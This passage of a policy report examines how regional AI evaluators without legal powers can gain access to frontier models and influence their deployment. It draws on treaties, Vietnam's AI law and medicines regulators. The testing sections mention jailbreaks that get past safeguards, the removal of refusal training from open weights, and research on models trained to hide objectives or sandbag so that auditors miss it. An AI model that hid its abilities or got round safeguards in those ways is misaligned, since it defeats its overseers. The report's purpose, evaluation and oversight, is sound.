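DEFA might even make access harder. According to JETRO, the draft protected companies from forced disclosure of source code, with exceptions for security. A government that wanted a developer's code for a safety test would need to fit the request within an exception. It could probably demand a model's weights more easily, since people do not normally call them source code. But a developer might argue that the protection should cover weights too, because they are at least as valuable to an AI company as its code.

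An evaluator whose request was refused would get no help from DEFA's dispute settlement either. By default, the ASEAN Charter sends disputes over ASEAN's economic agreements to the Protocol on Enhanced Dispute Settlement Mechanism (ASEAN, 2019), which replaced a 2004 version. Digital agreements often opt out of dispute settlement or limit it to selected provisions. For example, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile, New Zealand and South Korea limits it to non-discrimination, customs duties and cross-border data flows (World Economic Forum, 2025).

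Even if DEFA's AI provisions fell fully under the protocol, only governments could bring and answer cases. If a developer in Singapore refused to open its model to the Network and Vietnam complained, Vietnam would have to show that Singapore had broken a promise in DEFA. A promise to cooperate on AI doesn't commit Singapore to making its companies open their models. If the developer were in San Francisco, Vietnam would have no case, because the United States is not a party.

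The procedure might be more useful to the developer's side. If Vietnam forced a Singaporean company to hand over its source code, Singapore could argue that Vietnam had violated DEFA.

DEFA also lets members that are ready go ahead with a project while others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that this would stop ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member, according to Cepeda. Gan mentioned digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as early projects, but not AI testing.

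### Vietnam's AI law

A binding ASEAN treaty commits governments, but it takes national law to bind companies. For example, the members signed a binding agreement in 2002 on cross-border haze from forest and peat fires, but Indonesia, where many of the worst fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014. That year Singapore passed its own law, which allows it to fine companies, including plantation companies, whose fires abroad pollute its air.

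ASEAN members still have few national AI laws. ERIA counted only six members with explicit AI strategies, and a strategy need not bind companies. In November 2025, JETRO found that most members lacked AI rules.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI law in December 2025. The Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026 and applies to both Vietnamese and foreign organisations involved in AI in the country. It exempts AI used solely for defence and security.

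Vietnam's AI law divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use, and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the legal requirements. An outside body must certify some of these systems before anyone may use them. This is a form of advance approval, but it applies to finished systems, such as a diagnostic tool, rather than to the general-purpose models inside them.

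Vietnam's authorities can inspect high-risk systems periodically or when they see signs of a violation. If a system causes a serious incident, its developer and provider must fix, suspend or withdraw it and report the incident. The authorities can also order them to suspend, withdraw or reassess the system. So for AI systems used in Vietnam, the government has something close to the European Commission's power to block.

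Its power to compel access looks weaker. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical records and explain to the authorities what a system is for, how it works in general terms and how they control its risks. But the law does not appear to require these explanations to include source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. An inspector looking into a hospital's diagnostic system could probably demand its records and an explanation of its errors. If the inspector wanted the underlying model's weights, to test whether someone could remove its safeguards, the provider would have a better argument for refusing than in the EU.

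The penalty for a refusal is also less certain. The EU's AI Act caps the penalty at 3% of worldwide turnover, while Vietnam's law leaves much of the detail to government decrees. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a contact point in Vietnam, so the authorities can reach it. But a large American developer would lose much less by leaving Vietnam than by leaving the EU.

Vietnam has had little time to show how it will use these powers. Systems in operation when the law took effect generally have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. The authorities can intervene earlier if such a system threatens serious harm.

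ASEAN has none of these powers. If the AI Safety Network tested a chatbot and found that it gave patients dangerous advice, it could send the results to the ministry in Hanoi, which could open its own investigation or ignore them. An order to suspend the chatbot would apply only in Vietnam. To stop its use in Thailand or the Philippines, the Network would have to persuade the authorities there as well, and they could act only if their own laws allowed it.

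## How much can an evaluator learn without power to compel access?

An evaluator in Addis Ababa or Kuala Lumpur cannot order a developer to give it access to a model. It can still download open-weight models, pay to use others, ask developers for more access than customers get, or use another evaluator's results. It can learn a great deal about released models this way, but much less about the strongest models before their release, when its findings would matter most.

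### Downloading an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so an evaluator can test it without the developer's permission. The developer also can't watch the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, regularly examines Chinese models this way.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity. Two were not public, so their tasks are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

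On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 90%, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, which educational testers use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

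p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI found the values that best fit all the results and put them on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That gap changes the odds by a factor of roughly 13, so on a task that GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a chance of about 40%.

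CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier, though it seemed only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish. An evaluator that trusted DeepSeek's figures would have considerably overestimated the model.

Evaluators can also use the weights to test safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the model. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, although anyone with the weights can remove it, so the results show the minimum that a determined user could get from the model. To look for the maximum, an evaluator could remove the refusals itself, without asking Z.ai.

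An evaluator can learn little from the weights about how a developer trained the model, or about the filters and monitoring on the developer's own service. CAISI did not use Z.ai's API and warned that tests through it might give different results.

A bigger drawback is that by the time an evaluator can download a model, everyone else can too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tried to avoid this problem with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights were due to be released.

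This early warning rested on thinner evidence. The institutes ran only some of their tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored about 32%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark in this assessment, but CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between such reports probably means little.

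The private evaluator Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Few African evaluators have anything close to that much hardware. Brookings, a US think tank, cites a study of African data scientists in which only 1% had a graphics processor on their own premises. Another 4% paid for cloud access, and most of them could afford only about two hours a day on an older chip.

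Renting time on a model that someone else hosts is much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A regional evaluator could easily pay that. Building the simulated network would be harder because it takes experts, and the company hosting the model might be able to read the evaluator's prompts.

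Institutes smaller than the American and British ones are already doing this work. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October. The institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the model and the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap using a general index of capability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

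AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3. In December, AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held".

These estimates exclude models that developers have not released, so the real gap to the frontier is larger. An evaluator that can test only open models will know roughly what closed models could do half a year ago. It will also know what anyone can now do with open models when no safeguards apply, which may be more urgent for a government planning its defences.

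### Paying for public access

An evaluator without special access can test a closed model only through the public chatbot or API. The evaluator can start on the day of release and measure what ordinary users get. This is often what a regional evaluator needs, for example to check a chatbot's medical advice in Khmer with all its filters on.

Any paying customer could probably have run part of CAISI's GLM-5.2 study. To compare safeguards, CAISI tested the publicly available versions of American models with 30 malicious requests about hacking and 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

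For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. A paying customer who ran the same tests would have trouble telling whether a model was unable to write an attack or was refusing to.

These refusals also hinder legitimate work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards kept US frontier models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

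Black-box access means sending a model inputs and seeing only its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors limited to this access can miss failures that only rare inputs trigger, and cannot reliably tell why a model failed.

With white-box access, auditors can also see and change the weights and internal computations. They can then calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model fail, or train it a little further to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. To address the risk of theft, they suggested that auditors work on the developer's premises, or through an API that runs white-box tools without releasing the weights. The EU's implementing regulation now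 includes much of the technical access they asked for.

A later experiment at Anthropic supports them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team with only an API failed. Four teams is a small sample, however, and the training data helped a lot, while developers of open-weight models rarely publish theirs.

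White-box access doesn't guarantee an answer either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave auditors a mix of normal models and models trained to underperform on purpose. The auditors could not reliably tell them apart, even with access to the models' internals. A little extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the normal models too.

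Paid API access is therefore much more useful to a regional evaluator for finding dangers than for showing that a model is safe. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose to a patient, the evaluator can prove the danger without seeing the model's weights. But even after a thousand safe answers, the evaluator still doesn't know what a cleverer prompt or an hour of retraining would bring out.

The developer can also change the model between tests, which makes results hard to repeat, and it can read the evaluator's prompts. An evaluator can easily lose its access, because its attempts to extract dangerous answers look much like a criminal's and the developer can close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to ban or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. Without such a promise, an evaluator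 can usually publish what it finds, but it may lose its access afterwards.

### Agreements with developers

An evaluator with no legal power needs the developer's agreement to access a closed model before release or without its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute has secured more of this voluntary access than almost any other evaluator. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and no statute lets it demand a model or fine a developer that refuses.

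Voluntary access to models started slowly in the UK. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers endorsed government testing of models before release. But in April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access.

By 2026 the institute was in a much stronger position. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm says the institute has run the same tests of hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. That record gives developers a reason to cooperate, because few other bodies could confirm their claims as credibly.

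AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran "The Last Ones", an exercise in which the model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

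The exercise had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so its true ability was probably higher than measured.

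The findings quickly went out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then improved faster than that. Even at the old rate, an evaluator that gets a model five months late is studying one that can complete tasks only about half as long as the newest models can. The evaluator therefore needs access to each new version, so one good agreement is not enough. By September, AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1.

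The Mythos result is good evidence that voluntary testing can produce sound and useful findings. But Anthropic had little reason to fear those findings, because it had already said publicly that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, which the institute largely confirmed. Most of the detailed terms of voluntary testing agreements are not public, so outsiders generally can't tell whether a developer could have stopped the institute from publishing.

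Other governments have tried to follow the British example. On 12 June 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan to explore ways of accessing frontier models and to develop tests of how safely they work in different languages. The language tests could be very useful to the rest of ASEAN. But the plan does not guarantee access, and Microsoft may not be free to give access to models that belong to other developers.

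On the day Singapore signed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. South Korea's science ministry signed its own memorandum with Anthropic six days later, while the block was still in force. The memorandum covers safety evaluation, Korean-language misuse and tests of autonomous AI agents, and involves the Korea AI Safety Institute, according to oracore.dev's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties* (2026).

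Earlier that month, Anthropic had also said it would give Mythos to South Korea's internet security agency and several of the country's largest companies, but the US order blocked this too. South Korea could not count on getting the model even though it had an agreement with a willing developer.

The episode worried the national AI safety institutes. At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates asked to see relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Advance notice would let an institute finish a test in time or save its results, but it would not stop the US government from ending the test.

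Singapore's government seems to have accepted this. In July, a member of parliament asked how it would secure access to frontier AI if the US added restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it would accept being. MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, replied that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity but make up a small part of demand. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and said Singapore should "be realistic" and make the most of the models it could get. It planned to work with several providers and did not say how far behind would be acceptable.

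That is a sensible policy for a country that mainly wants to use AI. It works less well for an evaluator because safety testing, unlike most jobs, requires current models. Using several providers helps if one company withdraws, but not if most are American and the US government restricts them all.

African evaluators start at a greater disadvantage. Brookings quotes an African safety researcher who met scepticism when asking developers for access, and suggests that evaluators offer something developers lack, such as testing in African languages. Developers do most of their testing in English, and their safeguards may miss dangerous requests in other languages. An African Union evaluator with strong test sets in Hausa and Amharic could offer to run them in exchange for access. A developer would have less reason to share the weights or an early version, since testing a chatbot in Hausa requires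 neither.

### Relying on another evaluator

Reliance means that a regulator uses another body's assessment but makes its own decision. It is the cheapest route, and the only way most governments can learn anything about a model like Mythos. A ministry in Accra or Hanoi could read the British findings in April 2026 and tell its hospitals to update their software without having access to the model.

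Open models follow closed ones by some months, so such findings also help forecast what open models will be able to do. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". In July, Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, shortly before its weights were due to become public. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that it only helps if organisations beyond the large companies with early access can use it too. A regional evaluator could help by using British or American results to warn local organisations.

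An evaluator that relied on other organisations' tests would have to judge how far to trust them. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which ordered the June cut-off. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Anthropic also tests its competitors' models. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

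The numbers may still be right. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. CAISI and AISI also both found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, at least on shorter tasks. The weights of these Chinese models are public, so a sceptical evaluator in Nairobi could repeat some of the tests itself. It could not do that with Mythos and would have to rely on AISI's results.

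Relying on CAISI's and AISI's results also leaves gaps, because neither body chooses its tests with African or Southeast Asian users in mind and a result for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

The AI Office could eventually provide more information than either, because it can demand access that other evaluators have to negotiate. But Article 78 of the AI Act limits what it may share. Everyone who applies the Act must protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code, and must avoid undermining inspections and investigations.

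Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. The authority must first have a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervises AI under national law, could probably qualify.

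The ASEAN AI Safety Network probably could not receive EU findings under Article 78(5), which covers regulators of non-EU countries, because it regulates nobody and doesn't belong to any one country. An African Union evaluator would face the same objection. Even the UK's institute might not qualify on a strict reading, because it is not a regulator. A regional body could ask its members' regulators to sign arrangements with the Commission, but those regulators would then need permission to pass the information on. If the African Union wanted its evaluator to receive EU findings directly, it would need a broader reading of Article 78(5) or an amendment.

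Information that is not confidential is easier to share. Article 78(4) also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could probably tell a foreign body that a model had helped novices plan an attack without revealing the prompts or anything about how the model works. A developer might still object that the result itself was a business secret.

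These provisions don't require the AI Office to share anything, and it has little to share because it has not yet compelled an evaluation. Other evaluators still rely mainly on what CAISI and AISI choose to publish.

### The four routes compared

| Route | What it can measure | What it cannot measure | Earliest start | Who can end it | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight download | Capability, internal workings, and safeguards before and after tampering | Closed models, training data, filters on the developer's own service | When the weights become public | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; the developer can keep its next model closed | Almost anything, within the licence and the law |
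| Paid public access | What users get, in any language the evaluator can test | Abilities hidden by refusals, internal workings, most effects of retraining | The day of public release | The developer or its home state | Usually its own findings, at the risk of losing the account |
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer opens, sometimes with safeguards off | Whatever the developer withholds | Before release, if the developer agrees | The developer or its home state | What the agreement allows |
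| Reliance | What the other evaluator tested and disclosed | Languages, uses and versions that the other evaluator skipped | When the other evaluator shares its results | The other evaluator, or anyone who can end its access | Public results freely; confidential ones only with permission |

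## Can an evaluator change deployment without power to block it?

An evaluator that cannot block a model can still change how a developer releases it, mostly by giving a reason to act to someone else, such as a national regulator, a large buyer or the developer's own management. If none of them acts on a finding, it usually changes very little.

Scholars of international relations have long argued about why states keep treaties that nobody can force them to keep. Their answers help predict when a developer will listen to an evaluator that cannot block deployment.

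### Why states keep their promises

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally mean to comply with the treaties they sign. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can prove this with statistics. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. So they treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption and gave reasons to find it plausible. Officials don't have time to reweigh the pros and cons before every decision, so they follow the existing rule. States also negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and most officials feel obliged to obey the law.

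If this is right, most violations have causes other than defiance. Chayes and Chayes proposed that treaties are often ambiguous, that some states lack the capacity to carry them out, and that large social and economic changes take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, which fines would not have provided.

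On this "managerial" view, the best remedies are clearer rules, help and information, all of which an evaluator without legal power can supply.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but thought this proved much less than it seemed to about whether treaties need enforcement. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so the member concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply without enforcement because they choose treaties that ask little of them.

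Downs and colleagues therefore looked at what they called depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They modelled two states that both benefit from lower tariffs, although each would gain more in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, both return to high tariffs for T periods. In a simple version of the model, this deters cheating if

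G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

where G is the one-time gain from cheating, B is what the cheat loses in each period of punishment, and δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.95, as in their example, two periods of punishment multiply B by about 1.85, and permanent punishment multiplies it by 19. Starting from tariffs of 100%, two periods were enough to support a 5% cut. Even permanent punishment could support a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

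Their most useful example for AI is about oil tanker companies. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

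Both sides can cite this case. An inspector can check a tank in port much more easily than a discharge at sea, so better information helped. But Downs and colleagues doubt that information would have been enough if the tanker could have sailed anyway.

They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Punishment can also come from outside the treaty body. The political scientist Dai has studied regimes with no formal enforcement provisions where domestic enforcement still plays a role.

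### From states to companies

Chayes and Chayes recognised that many treaties between states are aimed at private conduct. A government can promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government may pass the necessary law and still miss the target. Even capable governments can fail to control private conduct. Inspectors traced parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme to suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

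Their reasons for expecting compliance apply less well to AI developers, which have not negotiated a treaty with a regional evaluator and have no legal duty to follow its advice. The argument about routine is the most applicable. Large developers have written safety policies and employ people to carry them out, so a finding that triggers one of those policies could delay a release without outside pressure. But a company can change its own policy much more easily than a state can change a treaty.

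Lack of capacity also explains less about why developers release unsafe models. Leading developers have far more engineers and computing power than any evaluator, so inability to fix a model is rarely the reason. They may not know about a problem, for example that their chatbot gives instructions in Hausa that it refuses to give in English. If the fix is cheap, telling them is probably enough. Governments are more likely to lack capacity. A ministry in Accra might be willing to act on a dangerous model but have nobody who can test it, and a regional evaluator could help a lot.

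The enforcement argument also applies well to AI developers, because they compete. A company that postpones a launch for a month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Companies are easier to discipline than states in one respect, because governments can fine them and customers can leave. But an evaluator without legal power has to rely on those governments and customers to discipline them.

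If developers accept nearly all of an evaluator's recommendations, the evaluator may be recommending only what they were already willing to do. Judging its influence therefore requires knowing what developers gave up to make the changes.

Giandomenico Majone (1997), in *The New European Agencies*, was more optimistic about what he called "regulation by information". The EU agencies he wrote about could not make binding rules, partly because of the Meroni doctrine. Majone argued that such an agency can still change behaviour by changing what people know and what they stand to gain. To do this it needs credibility, which comes from expertise, independence and membership of a professional network that would notice poor work. He thought an agency that has to persuade might sometimes achieve more than one that can give orders.

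Majone's argument is compatible with that of Downs and colleagues. An inspector's poor hygiene rating in a restaurant's window may close the restaurant without a closure order, because customers who read it punish the restaurant by eating somewhere else.

Together, these arguments suggest that information alone will produce changes that require little sacrifice, while those that require more will need somebody who can impose consequences for refusal. Four existing bodies provide a test of this because they assess things they cannot block.

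| Body | What it assesses | Can it compel evidence? | Who can act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Medicines Agency | Vaccines, complex medicines and other products important to public health | No, manufacturers apply | National medicines regulators |
| WHO prequalification | Medicines, vaccines and other health products | No, manufacturers apply | UN agencies, aid funds and national regulators |
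| US National Transportation Safety Board | Transport accidents | Yes, including by subpoena | Transport regulators, companies and Congress |
| ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office | Members' economies | No | Finance ministries and central banks |

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency (AMA) is probably the closest existing model for an African AI evaluator. The African Union's Assembly adopted the treaty creating the AMA in February 2019, and it took effect in November 2021 after the fifteenth ratification. The process took less than three years, compared with nine for the Malabo Convention.

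By February 2026, 31 states had ratified the treaty (ENA, *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty*, 2026). Nigeria became the 34th in October (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, 2026). Counts differ slightly, and *Charting a new course* (Salami and Agogo, 2026) puts the number of countries that had also deposited the paperwork at only 29. The agency's head, Delese Mimi Darko, has warned that fewer than 35 ratifications would limit its reach. South Africa, which has one of the continent's stronger regulators, had not ratified by July.

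The AMA opened in Kigali in October 2025. It concentrates on products that many national regulators would struggle to assess alone, such as new vaccines, and leaves products such as paracetamol to them. It gives a scientific opinion, and each national authority decides what to do with it. The agency cannot license or ban a medicine itself. In the EU, by contrast, an authorisation granted through the central procedure is valid in every member state. Some African regulators feared that the new agency would take over their work, and Darko has spent much effort reassuring them. "AMA is not there to replace any national agency", Darko told Adepoju (2026), in *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*.

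The best evidence on whether this arrangement works comes from a pilot that an African Union programme ran before the agency opened. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Eighteen manufacturers applied to take part and put forward 64 products. The programme shortlisted 24 products and later dropped three that did not meet its terms. African Union members appointed 78 assessors to review the data and 72 inspectors to check the factories.

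The teams carried out 24 inspections, 17 of them on site, covering plants in seven countries, including India, Switzerland and the United States. No African treaty could have forced a Swiss factory to admit them. The manufacturers presumably agreed because they wanted a listing that could help them sell in many African countries.

By the end of October 2025, the programme had given 12 products a positive opinion, rejected two and left the other seven for the AMA. The listed products took between 194 and 208 days, just within the target of 210. Joint assessments in the East African Community took a median of 553 days in 2015 and 259 in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

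The pilot therefore did well on access and findings, but its record on action was mixed. Côte d'Ivoire approved a product within two working days of the recommendation or listing, Tanzania within ten, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28. Ismail and colleagues give these as examples, not a full count of what national regulators did. They also report that many authorities went back to full national reviews, which cancelled much of the time saved.

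Some of these regulators had no legal basis for relying on the opinion, and others did not know how to handle product samples, renewals or later changes to the medicine. These problems look very much like the incapacity and ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes described. The review is inconsistent about how many countries have fixed their laws. In one place it says that 31 national regulators had the necessary legislation by mid-2025, and in another that only some of the 31 ratifying states did. The second account is more plausible, because an earlier review found in 2019 that only five countries had fully adopted the African Union's model law on medicines.

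However, the pilot required little of national regulators, since approving a useful medicine that experts have already checked saves work and pleases patients. Refusing a medicine that a local manufacturer wants to sell would be harder. Ismail and colleagues don't say whether any country kept the two rejected products off its market, so the pilot provides good evidence that an opinion can speed up approval but almost none that it can prevent a sale.

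Two of the authors work for the organisations they describe, one as head of the AMA and the other in the harmonisation programme, and the African Union's development agency supported the research. They are still fairly frank about the problems, such as some regulators registering products before the joint assessment was finished.

The AMA now has seven technical committees and advises manufacturers while they are still developing a product. Darko, writing in The New Times' *Africa* (2026), stressed that this advice is non-binding, and that it is valuable because it tells companies early what evidence regulators will want. An AI evaluator could similarly publish its tests before developers train their next models. Developers might train specifically for those tests, so the evaluator would have to keep some private.

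Funding is a weakness of the AMA. Each state that joins is supposed to make a seed contribution of $100,000, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*. If all 34 paid, the total would be $3.4 million, less than half of the $7.57 million that planners budgeted for staff for eight months of 2025.

The AMA may eventually gain influence through buyers as well as regulators. Eight African Union members have signed up to buy medical products together, and another 15 say they intend to, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Pooled Procurement Mechanism Seeks to Lower Medical Product Costs* (2026). If these countries agreed to buy only medicines that the agency had assessed favourably, a manufacturer could lose a large contract after an unfavourable opinion.

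An African AI evaluator could copy much of this, but it would mostly lack the national approval requirements that the AMA relies on. Selling an unregistered medicine is already illegal in most countries, so a manufacturer needs national approval and has a strong reason to seek an opinion that makes approval easier. Hardly any African country requires approval before a company offers an AI model. A developer would therefore gain little from a favourable opinion and could still sell its model after an unfavourable one.

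### WHO prequalification

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had more influence over manufacturers because large buyers use its assessments. It began prequalifying medicines in 2001, initially to help UN agencies buy treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer applies, WHO's assessors check the data and inspect the factory, and WHO adds the product to a public list if it passes.

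WHO cannot stop anyone from selling a medicine that fails prequalification. But the Global Fund, a major international funder of treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, generally requires the countries it supports to buy medicines that WHO has prequalified or that a regulator with high standards has approved. Prequalification supported a market of about $3.5 billion a year, according to a 2019 impact assessment. A manufacturer that loses its place on the list can lose access to much of that market even if it has broken no law.

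In 2004, WHO removed three HIV medicines made by the Indian company Ranbaxy from the list. Inspectors had found problems at a laboratory Ranbaxy had hired to show that its medicines worked in the body like the originals. A few months later, Ranbaxy found further discrepancies and withdrew all its remaining HIV medicines from the list. It commissioned new studies, and WHO began to relist its products the following year.

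Repeating the studies was expensive, and Ranbaxy could legally have kept selling to anyone willing to buy. Downs and colleagues would not expect information alone to produce such an expensive change. Ranbaxy made it because of the buyers' rules, much as oil tankers changed because of the ports.

With the manufacturer's consent, WHO also shares its full assessment with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days. An AI evaluator could do the same with test results that are too sensitive to publish.

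This much influence has drawbacks. Salami and Agogo note that critics see Africa's reliance on prequalification as a barrier to access. A small manufacturer with a good product may lose access to a market because it can't afford the process, and it has fewer legal protections than it would against a government ban. A regional AI evaluator whose results decided government contracts could shut out African or Southeast Asian start-ups in the same way. Even without legal power over them, it would need to give them a fair way to challenge its results.

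### The US National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, including every civil aviation accident in the country. It can enter a crash site, take the flight recorder and subpoena documents, but it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a safety rule. An AI evaluator with equivalent powers could compel access to a model but could not block its deployment.

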